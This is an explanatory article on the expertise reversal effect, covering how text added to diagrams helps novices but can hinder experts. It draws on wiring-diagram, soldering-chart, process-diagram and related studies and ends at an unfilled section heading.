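# The Expertise Reversal Effect in Choosing Between Diagram and Text Explanations

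## What changes when a reader becomes an expert

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that a format of explanation that works better for beginners can work worse for people who already know the material. Educational psychologists have found it with worked examples, glossaries and animations, and some of the clearest cases come from experiments in which they added explanatory text to a technical diagram or removed it. The effect matters to anyone who has to explain the same thing to readers with different levels of knowledge. That now includes people who study the insides of AI models, because their diagrams go to auditors and officials as well as fellow researchers.

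### One diagram, two readers

A motor wiring diagram in *Motor Control Circuits*, a chapter of All About Circuits' online electronics textbook, illustrates the problem. In the forward half of the circuit, pressing a spring-loaded Start button sends current to a coil marked M1, which switches the motor on. The coil also closes a contact, also marked M1, on a wire parallel to the button. Current keeps flowing through that contact after the operator releases Start, so the motor keeps running. Pressing the Stop button, which is closed at rest, breaks the circuit and lets the contact open again.

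A caption under the drawing could carry this description. An apprentice in the first week of training needs it, because the drawing doesn't explain that two symbols with the same label move together, or why the motor keeps running when the finger lifts. An electrician doesn't need it. Electricians call the arrangement a "three-wire circuit", which the glossary in BCcampus' *Control Circuit’s Source of Supply*, part of a Canadian trades textbook, defines by its holding contact and momentary pushbuttons. An electrician who knows the term also knows things the caption leaves out, for instance that after a power cut the motor will stay off until someone presses Start. It is unclear whether the caption does the electrician any harm, but research on expertise reversal suggests that skipping an unneeded explanation is sometimes harder than it seems.

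### Working memory and schemas

Working memory is where a person holds and combines new information, as when someone keeps a phone number in mind while looking for a pen. It can handle only a few items at once. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and people organise what they keep there into schemas, structures that let them treat many elements as one. In an arithmetic example from the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, an article for British teachers, a person who knows the answer to 25 × 4 finds 25 × 25 × 4 much easier because they can treat two of the three numbers as 100. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) gives the example of a beginner in English, who may see "Dog" as three separate letters where a practised reader sees one word.

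### Counting what a reader must hold in mind

Cognitive load theory researchers, who did most of this work, try to quantify the difference. An element is anything a reader has to process and learn, such as a symbol, a concept or a step in a procedure. Elements interact when they make sense only together, and element interactivity is the number of interacting elements that a given reader must hold in mind at once. Chemical symbols, for example, have low interactivity. There are more than a hundred of them and learning them takes effort, but a student can learn them one at a time because learning Na for sodium doesn't depend on knowing Cl for chlorine.

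Chen and colleagues count 28 elements that a novice must at some point hold in mind together to understand how to solve a/b = c for a. For someone who has the whole procedure in long-term memory, they count 1. The novice's count starts with the equation's five symbols and the goal, which make six elements. The student then has to notice the denominator b, see that it must be removed, multiply the left side by b and arrive at ab/b, which brings the count to 10. Multiplying the right side by b as well, to keep the two sides equal, brings it to 13, and the seven symbols in the new line, ab/b = cb, bring it to 20. Cancelling one b against the other, leaving a on its own and recognising the answer bring the total to 28.

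The elements of the motor circuit can be counted the same way, at least as an illustration. The apprentice has to keep in mind four parts (Start, Stop, coil and contact) and the resting state of three of them, which makes seven elements. Two links between parts bring the count to nine: the contact bypasses Start, and the coil moves the contact. The apprentice also has to follow the sequence: the operator presses Start, the coil energises, the contact closes, the operator lets go, current continues by the other path, and Stop breaks it. That makes about fifteen elements, while the electrician has only one to keep in mind and so has room for larger questions. Later in its chapter, All About Circuits adds a reverse direction, and then time-delay relays that prevent anyone from reversing a large fan while it is still spinning. A reader who is still working out each button and contact is unlikely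 to notice that the new relays make two of the older safety contacts unnecessary.

These counts are less exact than they look. For the equation 3x = 9, Chen and colleagues count only the symbols in three lines of working and get 15. The same rule would give 16 for a/b = c, not 28, because it ignores the mental steps between the lines. They concede that element interactivity is always an estimate, since it depends on a judgement of what the reader already knows. They argue that the imprecision doesn't matter when researchers compare very large differences. That is reasonable for a comparison of 28 with 1, but less helpful for a reader who knows half the material.

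### Load that comes from the presentation

Some of what a reader must hold in mind comes from the subject itself, however it is explained. Cognitive load theorists call this intrinsic load. Extraneous load is working-memory effort that the presentation causes and that understanding does not require. If the caption to the motor diagram is on the next page, the apprentice has to remember a phrase about "the contact beside Start" while turning back to find the symbol, then return for the next phrase. Chen and colleagues estimate that a geometry problem with its solution steps printed apart from the figure involves eight elements, most of them searches for the angle in question. With the steps written onto the figure, they estimate two.

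Intrinsic and extraneous load add up, and learning suffers when the sum exceeds what working memory can hold. If the subject is easy, a reader can cope with a clumsy presentation. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect is a Variant of the More General Element Interactivity Effect*, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2017) therefore expect the choice of format to matter only when the material is complex for the particular reader.

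The source of the extraneous load also depends on the reader. A novice with too little guidance has to search by trial and error. According to *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007), experts with too much guidance have to reconcile the text with what they already know. For example, an electrician has to check a caption that would save an apprentice from searching.

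Falling interactivity explains why added explanations stop helping experts, but not by itself why they would begin to hurt. If knowledge turns fifteen elements into one, the expert should have capacity to spare, and a superfluous caption should use very little of it. Explaining the harm also requires the claims that matching text against memory takes up a good deal of working memory and that readers often cannot ignore text they do not need. Kalyuga relies on both claims. They are empirical, and there are rival explanations of the same results.

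### Full and partial reversal

The expertise reversal effect occurs when the format that works better for novices works worse than the alternative for readers with more prior knowledge. Researchers usually express the difference between formats as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If novices average 12 points out of 20 on a test with a captioned diagram and 8 with the bare diagram, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is (12 − 8) / 4, or 1.0. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Kalyuga's review orders each pair of formats so that the effect size for novices is positive, which means a negative effect size for experts marks a reversal.

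The scores below are invented, with a standard deviation of 4 throughout.

| Readers | Diagram with text | Diagram alone | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 12 | 8 | +1.0 |
| Experts, full reversal | 15 | 18 | −0.75 |
| Experts, partial reversal | 17 | 17 | 0 |

In a full reversal, each group does significantly better with a different format, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. In a partial reversal, the advantage shrinks or disappears for one group, which is usually the experts, as in the table, but can be the beginners. In one experiment that Kalyuga reviews, trainees who were already somewhat familiar with relay circuits at first learned about equally well from worked examples and practice problems. They learned more from the problems only after intensive training.

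The experts in the table outscore the beginners in every cell. According to the Chartered College of Teaching article, this is the usual result even in a full reversal, when the format that works better for beginners works worse for experts. An expert given a needless caption still knows more than a novice, but has learned less than he or she might have without it.

Sample size affects whether a result is labelled a partial or a full reversal. Kalyuga's review includes a comparison by Calisir and Gurel of ordinary linear text with a mixed form of hypertext. Knowledgeable readers did better with the linear text, with a large effect size of 0.90, but Kalyuga lists only ten of them and the difference was not significant. Under the strict definition that is a partial reversal, though a bigger study might have found a full one. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller suggest that a study may also find only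 a partial reversal because the two groups were too close in knowledge. This is plausible, but it makes a partial result hard to count against the theory, because a critic can never be sure that the more expert group knew enough.

### Who counts as an expert

Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean the ability to perform fluently in a specific class of tasks, typically shown by skipping intermediate steps. By that standard, a preschool child can be an expert at paper-folding. Professional expertise takes years to develop, but the experiments rarely run that long. Kalyuga and colleagues chose narrow tasks for their training studies so that people would improve noticeably within several weeks. Leahy and Sweller treated the same primary-school pupils as novices when they first learned to read a bus timetable and as relative experts two weeks later. Other researchers gave a class a pretest and split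 it at the median score. In the wiring-diagram experiments, the experts were trainees at a later stage of their training, so they differed from their earlier selves much less than a working electrician differs from a first-week apprentice.

Under this narrow meaning of expertise, a senior professional can be a novice at reading explanations of AI. A circuit explanation describes which internal parts of an AI model produced a behaviour and how they acted on one another. The model acquires these parts in training rather than from an engineer's design, so researchers have to reconstruct the circuit afterwards, and they often draw it as a graph of nodes and arrows. A researcher reads the explanation to check whether the proposed mechanism is right. An auditor may need it to judge whether a developer's safety claim holds up, and an official may need to know whether this kind of evidence can support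 a rule. Either of them can have decades of professional standing and still be a novice in the sense used in the experiments, because they have no practice with these graphs, while a junior researcher who has spent a month reading them may count as an expert.

### Origins

The question is older than the term "expertise reversal effect". Kalyuga traces it to the American psychologist Lee Cronbach, who in 1967 set out the study of aptitude-treatment interactions, cases in which the better teaching method depends on the student. "Aptitude" covered almost any personal characteristic, from knowledge to learning style and personality. Most of these gave inconsistent results, but prior knowledge was more consistent. In a 1976 review of the evidence, Sigmund Tobias found that detailed support improved learning in unfamiliar subjects but made no significant difference in familiar ones.

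The programme nevertheless had little influence on classrooms. Kalyuga blames its tests, which were better suited to selecting people than to diagnosing what they knew, and its neglect of the mental processes that might make a method work for one student and fail for another. Tobias had also proposed that experimenters create the difference in knowledge themselves by training people in a task before comparing methods.

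In the 1990s Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller did in effect what Tobias had proposed. They trained technical apprentices from novice level upwards and compared formats at several stages, beginning with electrical wiring diagrams. Because the same people moved from novice to expert, the experts could not simply have been abler students to begin with. The researchers had predicted a reversal, reasoning that text a beginner needs becomes repetition for someone who has learned its content. They and Paul Ayres named it the "expertise reversal effect" in a 2003 review.

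## How text added to a diagram helps novices and hinders experts

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller predicted a reversal based on earlier work about layout. *Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (Chandler and Sweller, 1991) reported six experiments on instructions that combine diagrams with text, using material from electrical engineering and biology. When neither the diagram nor the text made sense alone, people learned more from an integrated format, with each piece of text next to the part it describes, than from the usual layout, with the text in a separate block. One experiment ran for three months in an industrial training setting, and the integrated format kept its advantage throughout.

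Other material contained a diagram that people could understand without help. Moving the text onto this kind of diagram brought no benefit, and in three of the experiments Chandler and Sweller found that adding a commentary could reduce learning, even when they placed it beside the relevant parts. Suppose a diagram of the heart and lungs uses arrows to show the flow of blood. A note saying that blood from the lungs enters the left atrium would repeat what an arrow already shows. The reader would have to read the note, find the arrow and compare the two to discover that the note adds nothing.

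The split-attention effect is the extra effort of searching back and forth between separate sources that make sense only together. Placing the sources together reduces this effort. The redundancy effect is the effort of processing a source that repeats what the reader already has, and the remedy is to delete that source. Which remedy applies depends on whether the reader can understand the diagram alone. A designer should therefore put the motor circuit's caption next to the symbols for the apprentice and remove it for the electrician.

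### What the text does for a novice

*Managing Split-attention and Redundancy in Multimedia Instruction* (Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, 1999) used a diagram from a soldering course that takes a novice a lot of work to read. This "fusion diagram" shows whether a mixture of tin and lead is solid, liquid or in a soft "plastic" state in between. Temperature is on the vertical axis and the ratio of tin to lead is on the horizontal axis. Curves mark the borders between the states.

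Suppose an apprentice knows all of this but has never used the diagram to choose a solder. A block of text beside it explains what happens when solder with 60% tin and 40% lead cools. The apprentice has to find 60/40 on the horizontal axis, work out that cooling means moving straight down from there, and look for the borders of the plastic state along that line, all while remembering what the text said. Kalyuga and colleagues point out that this work is only preparation for learning, but it uses the same working memory as learning does.

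The apprentice still needs the text. The bare diagram contains the same curves, but it doesn't explain that cooling is a downward movement or why it matters how long the solder stays plastic. (If the joint moves during that time, the connection may be weak.) Text that explains these points supplies part of the schema that the novice lacks. According to Kalyuga's review, a schema directs attention as well as grouping elements together, so someone who has one knows where to look first and what to do next. Good text gives a novice the same guidance.

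Putting the text on the diagram keeps this guidance and removes the search. But it also changes how the whole page looks, so the benefit of an integrated format doesn't prove by itself that searching was the problem. The second experiment by Kalyuga and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They kept the text separate from a wiring diagram and printed matching words and parts in the same colour. The trainees learned better, even though the colours added no information about the circuit and only made the right part easier to find.

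Another solution is to read the text aloud, so that the trainee can keep looking at the diagram. Many psychologists think that working memory handles sounds and images partly separately, so speech would also free some of its capacity. Listeners still have to know where to look. Kalyuga and colleagues cite a study by Jeung, Chandler and Sweller in which primary-school pupils studied geometry figures. Spoken text helped when a figure required little searching, but when it required a lot, speech helped only if the relevant part of the figure flashed on the screen.

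### Repeating the page and repeating the reader's knowledge

The first soldering experiment, reported in *When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (Kalyuga, 2000), tested the effect of presenting the same text in spoken and written form at once. Kalyuga and colleagues recruited 34 first-year apprentices with little or no soldering experience. Eleven studied the fusion diagram with written text, eleven with spoken text, and twelve with both. The apprentices who only heard the text scored higher than both other groups, including the one that also saw the same words on screen. The listening-only group also rated the instructions as less difficult.

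All of these apprentices were novices, so this loss has nothing to do with expertise. They were cross-checking two copies of the same text, both in front of them. In the 2007 review, Kalyuga calls this the redundancy effect in the narrow sense and distinguishes it from expertise reversal, where readers cross-check the text against something already in long-term memory. An editor can find duplicated sentences by proofreading, but proofreading won't show which sentences duplicate what a particular reader already knows.

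The distinction is useful but not as sharp as it sounds. The heart diagram is sufficient only for readers who know that the arrows stand for blood and can find the left atrium. Chandler and Sweller's readers in 1991 must have known at least that much. So even the narrow redundancy effect depends on what readers know when one source is a diagram and the other is text. The exception is when both sources are identical texts, as in the soldering experiment.

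Readers with intermediate knowledge are harder to serve than novices or experts. Kalyuga suggests that they should ideally get guidance for the parts they don't know and rely on their own knowledge for the rest. A trainee who recognises the holding contact in the motor circuit but has never seen a time-delay relay needs about half of the caption, but has to read all of it unless something indicates which half.

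### Why experts don't just skip the text

An expert electrician sees the contact beside the Start button in the motor circuit and recognises the arrangement at once. A note explaining that the contact "seals in" the circuit when the coil energises is redundant for them, but they still read it, work out which part it refers to, and compare it with what they know. If they are used to the term "holding contact", they also have to decide whether "sealing in" means the same thing or whether this circuit has some peculiarity. The electrician spends time and attention confirming that the circuit has no peculiarity, and there may be a dozen more notes on the drawing.

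Kalyuga cites Richard Mayer's observation that an expert's way of thinking about a subject can conflict with the one in the instructions, and argues that reconciling them also takes mental effort. A correct caption can cause this conflict as easily as a wrong one, since there is often more than one sensible way to explain a circuit. The Chartered College of Teaching article mentions a similar case outside engineering, a study by Oksa and colleagues in which readers who knew Shakespeare well checked the explanatory notes in the text against their own interpretations.

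Experts can't easily avoid this checking when the text is integrated into the diagram. They could skip a separate block of text, but it is much harder to look at a contact without reading the sentence printed beside it. The placement that saves novices a search therefore puts experts at a disadvantage.

Some of the best evidence on placement comes from a study without diagrams. Yeung and colleagues, whose results Kalyuga tabulates, gave readers a text with definitions of difficult words, placed either directly above each word or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text slightly better with the definitions above the words (d = 0.30, 48 pupils), while university students understood it better with the glossary (d = −0.53, 28 students). Both versions contained the same definitions, so the university students did worse because of where the definitions were. The two groups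 differed in age and schooling as well as vocabulary, so it is harder to say why the effect reversed between them, but the comparison of placements within each group is fair.

Timing may matter as much as placement. According to Kalyuga's article on narration, repetition interferes with learning only when the reader has to coordinate both versions at once. Reading the second version after finishing the first is revision, which does no harm. On this view, an electrician could read a caption after studying the circuit, and it would take extra time but not interfere with learning.

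### The wiring-diagram experiments

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1998) tested whether the same kind of text could help trainees at first and hinder them later. According to Kalyuga's review, they first compared what novice electrical trainees learned from different versions of wiring-diagram instructions. They compared the formats again after giving all the trainees the same intensive training, and once more after further training. They tested performance and asked the trainees how difficult they had found the instructions.

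The researchers made the tasks more complex with each stage, so the "experts" at the last stage were applying their knowledge of how that type of circuit works to harder material, not studying a circuit they knew by heart. If there had been nothing left for them to learn, no format could have produced better results than another.

When the trainees were novices, they learned best from a diagram with embedded text. After the first round of training, the embedded text became less effective and the diagram alone became more effective. After further training, trainees who had the diagram alone did better on the tests than those who had the embedded text, and rated their instructions as easier to process.

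Kalyuga's review gives the effect sizes below. A positive number means the group with text did better, and the figures in brackets are the numbers of trainees. The last row is from a later study in which the same researchers used spoken text and a chart for setting machine tools.

| Test | Form of text | Novices | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagrams: operation and troubleshooting | Written, on the diagram | +1.67 (17) | −0.44 (30) |
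| Wiring diagrams: fault-finding | Written, on the diagram | +1.89 (17) | −0.88 (30) |
| Cutting-speed charts | Spoken | +1.18 (30) | −0.62 (38) |

A hypothetical test marked out of 20 shows the size of the fault-finding effect after training, −0.88. If fifteen trainees had text on the diagram, fifteen had the bare diagram, and scores in each group had a standard deviation of 4 points, the average with text would be about 3.5 points lower, for instance 10.5 against 14. If the scores followed a bell curve, about twelve of the fifteen trainees with the bare diagram would beat the average trainee with text. The groups would still overlap a good deal, so a randomly chosen trainee with the bare diagram would outscore a randomly chosen trainee with text about 73 times in 100.

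The same calculation for the novices gives a gap of about 7.6 points in favour of the text, so a trainee with the text would outscore one without it about 91 times in 100. In both studies, text helped novices roughly twice as much as it hurt trained readers, or more. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the material became harder between stages and the spread of scores may have changed with it. But they suggest that leaving out necessary text is worse than including unnecessary text.

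The groups were very small. The numbers in the table appear to count both formats together, so the novice results for wiring diagrams come from about eight trainees in one format and nine in the other. The study followed the same people but has 17 novices and 30 experts, probably because some novices studied another format, with text and diagram apart, and are not counted in this comparison. If so, the before and after figures do not come from exactly the same trainees, although all the trainees came from the same pool and had the same training.

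The groups were small, so the margins of error are wide. If the 30 trained participants were split evenly, the standard formula gives a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of about −1.6 to −0.1 for fault-finding. For operation and troubleshooting it is about −1.2 to +0.3, which includes zero. On these figures, only the fault-finding test shows a full reversal, and the other shows a partial one. The size of the benefit to novices is also uncertain, but its direction is clear because the low end of the interval is above 0.5 on both tests. Where a study reported too little data, Kalyuga used the larger standard deviation available, so some effects in the review may be too small.

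The difficulty ratings fit the theory well. If trained readers had scored lower with added text just because it bored them, they would have had no particular reason to call it harder. But a rating is a person's opinion of the instructions, not a direct measure of working memory. Trainees who understood less may call the material difficult whatever the cause, and they may have understood less for other reasons, such as how actively they worked on it.

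### The cutting-speed chart

The later study, *Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction* (Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, 2000), used speech in place of written text and a nomogram in place of wiring diagrams. A nomogram is a chart, which machinists use here to find how fast a drill or lathe should turn. The first experiment divided inexperienced trade apprentices among four formats: the diagram with written text, with spoken text, with both, or alone. Spoken text worked better than written text. The table above compares only the spoken-text and diagram-only groups, so for this study too it has fewer novices than trained participants.

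In Kalyuga's article on narration, apprentices given the bare diagram saw only the chart. In the spoken format, the screen also showed the heading of each step, such as selecting the cutting speed. When an apprentice clicked a heading, a voice in the headphones explained the step. For a bronze workpiece, the voice told them to look up the range of cutting speeds for bronze in a table, then find the diagonal line on the chart for the lowest available speed in that range. As it spoke, animations and highlights marked the relevant parts of the chart.

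As novices, the apprentices did very poorly with the bare chart and found it harder to understand. After intensive computer-based training, the formats did not differ significantly. After more training, the apprentices with the bare chart scored higher and rated it easier. The effect size went from 1.18 to −0.62, much as it did for the wiring diagrams. If the 38 trained apprentices were split evenly, the interval for −0.62 runs from about −1.3 to just above zero, so this reversal is also less certain than the benefit to novices.

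The 1.18 does not measure the effect of the explanations alone, because the novices with spoken text also had headings that put the steps in order and highlights that showed them where to look. The geometry study suggests that whether speech helps at all can depend on such pointers. A chart with the same headings and highlights but no explanations would have been a stricter comparison. It might have shown that novices need directions through the chart as much as they need an explanation of it.

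The last stage raises a bigger problem. Both groups now saw their instructions for 45 seconds, exactly the length of the narration, which began when the chart appeared and ran through the steps without a break. An apprentice who already knew how to read these charts might need perhaps fifteen seconds to read one, so he could go over the bare chart three times. An equally knowledgeable apprentice in the narration group had to read the chart while listening to the steps at a fixed pace.

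Kalyuga had good reasons for this design. Giving both groups the same time ensured that neither studied for longer, and the theory concerns text that people cannot ignore. But apprentices could start each explanation with a click in the first version and not in the last, so they lost control over the narration as they gained expertise. The experiment cannot show how much of the reversal came from each change. It shows that trained apprentices learned less when they had to listen to an explanation at a fixed pace, but not that explanations harm experts in general.

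Time pressure also mattered in *When redundant on-screen text in multimedia technical instruction can interfere with learning*, a later set of experiments with 25 technical apprentices. When instruction time was limited, apprentices who heard and read the same explanation of a diagram at separate times did better, and found it less demanding, than those who heard and read it simultaneously. This supports Kalyuga's view that repetition is harmful mainly when two versions compete for attention. The results may not apply to someone reading a printed diagram with no time limit.

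The wiring-diagram study is closer to that situation, because its text was written and a trainee could at least try to ignore it. However, its tabulated comparison was between text on the diagram and no text, so we can't tell from it whether trained readers would have been hindered by a caption at the foot of the page, or by one that appeared only on request. Kalyuga recommends that designers make narration easy for experienced learners to switch off. That seems sensible, but it assumes that learners know when they no longer need it.

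## When novices cannot read the diagram

In the wiring-diagram experiments, the added text explained to novices both how the circuit worked and how to read the drawing. Some readers need only one of these explanations. A machine operator may know what a motor starter does and still be unable to follow a drawing of one. Plain prose would probably suit the operator better than the diagram alone, while an engineer could understand the same circuit faster from the drawing.

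### Knowing the subject and knowing the notation

Domain knowledge is knowledge of what a diagram explains, such as how a holding contact keeps a motor running. Notation knowledge is knowledge of how to read that kind of diagram. In North American motor diagrams, two short parallel lines separated by a gap in the wire represent an open contact. In electronics schematics, nearly the same mark represents a capacitor, so a radio engineer who is new to motor controls could find the drawing familiar and still misread it.

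Since a reader can have either kind of knowledge without the other, there are four kinds of reader.

| Reader knows | Example for the motor circuit | Format the reader is likely to need |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and notation | Working electrician | The bare diagram |
| Subject only | Operator who has run the motor for years | Plain text, or the diagram with a key to its symbols |
| Notation only | Drafter who copies such drawings from engineers' sketches | The diagram, with text on why the circuit behaves as it does |
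| Neither | Apprentice in the first week | Text first, then the diagram with text next to its parts |

The right-hand column is inferred from separate findings because no single experiment covered all four kinds of reader. In Kalyuga's training studies, trainees learned about circuits and circuit diagrams together, so they moved directly from the bottom row to the top.

The operator is the easiest of these readers to misjudge. A colleague who asks the operator about motors will find an expert and may hand over the diagram without any explanation. Another colleague, seeing the operator struggle with it, may explain motor starters in full, though the operator already knows most of that. A short key to the symbols might be enough. An official who knows how banks use a lending model could be in the same position when shown a graph of the model's internal parts, or heatmaps of them, which novices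 also find hard to read.

Some evidence favours teaching the notation first to people who lack both kinds of knowledge. Kalyuga reviews an experiment by Clarke and colleagues in which students used spreadsheets to learn mathematics. Students who barely knew spreadsheets learned more mathematics if they had spreadsheet lessons beforehand than if they learned both together (d = 1.47, 8 students). Those who already knew spreadsheets did slightly better with the combined lessons (d = −0.30, 12 students). The groups were tiny and a spreadsheet is not a diagram, but the difficulty is similar because a beginner has to work out how to use either one while also trying to learn from it.

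A key to the notation will not help everyone. In a study by Seufert that Kalyuga also reviews, students received help connecting a scientific text to its pictures. Those with the least knowledge could not use this help because they lacked the basic concepts of the subject.

### Trained and untrained readers of process diagrams

Notation knowledge is hard to study separately because people usually learn it along with the subject. Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues (2012) came close to isolating it in *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions*. They asked 196 university students about the procedures of a project office in an invented financial company. Of these, 155 were postgraduates in Eindhoven and Berlin who had studied process modelling, and 41 were students in Sydney from a range of disciplines who had not. Before reading any description of the procedures, both groups got about 1.9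 of the six multiple-choice questions right, so neither group started out knowing more about the subject.

The diagrams were in BPMN, a standard flowchart notation for business processes. Rounded boxes stand for activities, arrows for their order and diamonds for decisions, and each person or team has a separate lane. The written version was a numbered list of short sentences, each naming who does what, with the exceptions at the end. For example, if the project team finds errors at step 4, the process goes back to step 2. The researchers checked that the two versions contained the same information.

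Each student read one version, answered the questions, then read the other version and answered the same questions again. The table shows how many more questions students got right, on average, after each reading. The figures for trained students combine the two European universities.

| Readers | Read first | Gain from first version | Further gain from second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (87) | Diagrams | +1.4 | −0.2 |
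| Trained (68) | Text | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Untrained (19) | Diagrams | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Untrained (22) | Text | +0.8 | +0.9 |

After the first reading, trained students had gained more from the diagrams and untrained students more from the text, by about 0.4 of a question in each case. This pattern resembles a reversal but does not meet the strict definition. In the researchers' one-sided tests, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the trained students' about 5 times in 100, and one as large as the untrained students' about 24 times in 100.

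Ottensooser and colleagues base their conclusion on a different comparison, in which the diagrams alone significantly improved the trained students' scores but not the untrained students' scores. This evidence is weaker than it seems because only 19 untrained students read the diagrams first, and a real gain is harder to detect in a group of 19 than in a group of 87. The advantage of diagrams differed by about 0.8 of a question between the untrained and trained students, with a margin of error of roughly 1.1 either way, estimated from the spread of all the gains. The notation account predicts this pattern, but the study is too small to establish it.

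The effect of reading order also supports this. Untrained students gained 0.4 of a question from the diagrams alone but 0.9 from the same diagrams after reading the text, and the second gain was clearly significant. Perhaps the text helped them interpret the symbols. A student who has just read that errors at step 4 send the team back to step 2 can find the backward arrow and work out what the diamond beside it means.

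The text added almost nothing for the untrained students who had started with the diagrams, though it should have helped them too if that were the whole explanation. By then they were well into a 39-page workbook and answering the same six questions for the third time, so they may have stuck to their earlier answers. The trained students' scores fell a little when they read the text after the diagrams. Ottensooser and colleagues doubt that they were tired, since scores did not fall among those who read the text first, and suggest that the written format was unfamiliar. Redundancy could also explain the fall, but it was too small to rule out chance.

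Ottensooser and colleagues also asked students about their habits. They report that how comfortable students felt with flowcharts did not predict how much they learned from the diagrams, but how often they worked with flowcharts did. The published estimate and standard error for the second result do not produce the test statistic printed beside them, so one of the three is probably a misprint. Students who read a lot of fiction gained more from the text and less from the diagrams. If these results hold up, asking readers whether they are comfortable with diagrams is a poor way to find out which format they need.

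### What practised readers see in a drawing

Learning a diagram's symbols is only part of learning to read it. LabVIEW is a graphical programming language for measurement and control, in which programmers connect boxes with wires as in a circuit diagram. In *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, Green and Petre (1992) compared it with textual notations for conditional logic, the parts of a program that determine what happens under which conditions. *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, reports that people took twice as long to answer questions about the graphical versions.

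Green and Petre had expected the result to depend on the kind of question. Some notations make it easy to see which action follows from given conditions, and others which conditions lead to a given action. LabVIEW has a notation of each kind. Each notation suited its own kind of question, but the effect was smaller than Green and Petre expected, and the general slowness of the diagrams outweighed it.

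Marian Petre's explanation concerns secondary notation, her and Green's term for using layout and other informal cues to show structure. In the motor diagram, for example, the drafter places the holding contact directly below the Start button. The circuit would work the same way if the contact were at the far end of the drawing with longer wires, but an electrician recognises the arrangement partly from where the parts are, which nobody lists in a key to the symbols.

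Green and Petre observed expert electronics designers and novice LabVIEW programmers. The designers used spatial groupings and chose strategies to suit the problem. The LabVIEW programmers seemed unaware of the groupings and sometimes changed strategy mid-task. Petre, Blackwell and Green (1998), in *Cognitive Questions in Software Visualisation*, add that novices tend to assume that whatever is most visible is most important, while experts know what to ignore. Petre concludes in *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995) that the choice between text and pictures matters less than how well a representation supports the conventions that experts expect.

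But the two groups were reading different notations, so the observations can't separate the reader's skill from the quality of the drawings. Electronics has had longer than LabVIEW to develop layout conventions. Novices' trouble with LabVIEW also doesn't extend to all diagrams. Blackwell and colleagues describe an experiment by Scanlan in which programming students understood conditional logic faster and more accurately from flowcharts than from text, even in simple cases.

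Knowledge of one notation can also help people read another. Baroth and Hartsough, whose work Blackwell and colleagues summarise, reported from more than 40 projects that LabVIEW and a similar language made development faster. They attributed much of this to better communication with their customers, who were engineers and scientists used to circuit diagrams. The reports came from enthusiastic users, and the only direct comparison was between two teams building the same system. Still, the customers' experience with circuit diagrams would explain why they worked well with diagrams that slowed readers down in the laboratory.

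Petre's observation that experts know what to ignore is hard to reconcile with Kalyuga's claim that experts often can't avoid processing text they don't need. They may differ because Kalyuga's experts were trainees with a few weeks of practice, while Petre's were working designers. The ability to ignore unneeded information may take years to develop. A familiar symbol may also be easier to ignore than a sentence. If long practice does develop this ability, experiments on trainees overstate the harm that unnecessary captions do to professionals.

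### Pictures of familiar things

Richard Mayer and colleagues' studies between 1990 and 2000, which compared illustrated text explanations with text alone, show a different pattern. Kalyuga reports that the illustrations usually helped students with little prior knowledge but not those who knew more. Mayer called this the individual differences principle and attributed it to knowledgeable readers' ability to fill in what the text leaves out. For example, someone who already knows how a pump works can picture the valve opening while reading about it.

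Kalyuga reports that the median benefit of illustrations was larger for less knowledgeable students than for more knowledgeable ones, by 0.60 on questions about what they remembered and by 0.80 on questions that required them to apply it. These figures are differences between the two groups' effect sizes, so they do not show that illustrations harmed anyone. Kalyuga describes the advantage as disappearing, which would make this a partial reversal.

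Readers need little knowledge of notation to understand a drawing of a pump because its layout matches the pump's. If the valve is below the piston in the drawing, it is below the piston in the pump. A reader who has never seen the inside of a pump still knows what "below" and "inside" mean. In an abstract network, by contrast, the distance between two boxes may mean nothing, and a line may mean "causes", "is part of" or "see also".

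Even ordinary pictures depend on conventions. *Correction: A Picture is Worth 84.1 Words* cites the experience of Bishop, who taught children in a non-Western culture. The children got much less from pictures than Bishop had hoped because they had difficulty with perspective, the left-to-right order of comic-strip panels, and poses meant to suggest movement. Most adults in a country full of comics and advertisements have forgotten learning these conventions.

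Adding familiar pictures can produce a full reversal. In a study that Kalyuga reviews, Lee and colleagues taught middle-school students about gases with a computer simulation. One version showed temperature, pressure and volume as words and numbers. The other added icons, such as burners for temperature and weights for pressure. Students with little science knowledge learned more with the icons (d = 1.60, 64 students), while more knowledgeable students learned less with them (d = −1.39, 63 students). The reversal occurred only when the material involved two of the three quantities at a time. With all three at once, the icons helped both groups, presumably because the task was hard enough that the more knowledgeable students needed them too.

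Pictures of familiar things are not always the best choice for novices. In *Introductory Circuit Analysis Learning From Abstract and Contextualized Circuit Representations*, Johnson, Butcher and colleagues (2014) taught 162 students from outside engineering to calculate the total resistance of a parallel circuit. Some students saw drawings of batteries and light bulbs, while others saw standard engineering symbols, such as the zigzag line for a resistor. The students who learned from the symbols did better afterwards, both on problems like those in the lesson and on less similar ones, even though the test problems were worded in everyday terms.

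Johnson and colleagues suggest that symbols help students attend to the structure of a circuit, while pictures draw their attention to details that change from one problem to the next. A student who has learned about light bulbs has to notice that a loudspeaker plays the same part in the calculation. In the gas simulation, Lee and colleagues added pictures to the symbols, whereas Johnson and colleagues replaced the symbols with pictures, so the students with pictures never practised the abstract form. The circuit lesson also used only a few components and explained them, so its notation was much easier to learn than that of a full wiring diagram or a BPMN chart.

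The same experiment also tested labels. Some students saw no names on the components, some saw printed names, and some had to type in the names and values themselves, after which the program showed them the right answers. On problems like those in the lesson, students who typed the labels did better than both other groups. This suggests that novices may learn a notation better by using it than by reading a key, although the program also corrected them, and typing may have made them spend longer on each diagram.

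### Maps of ideas
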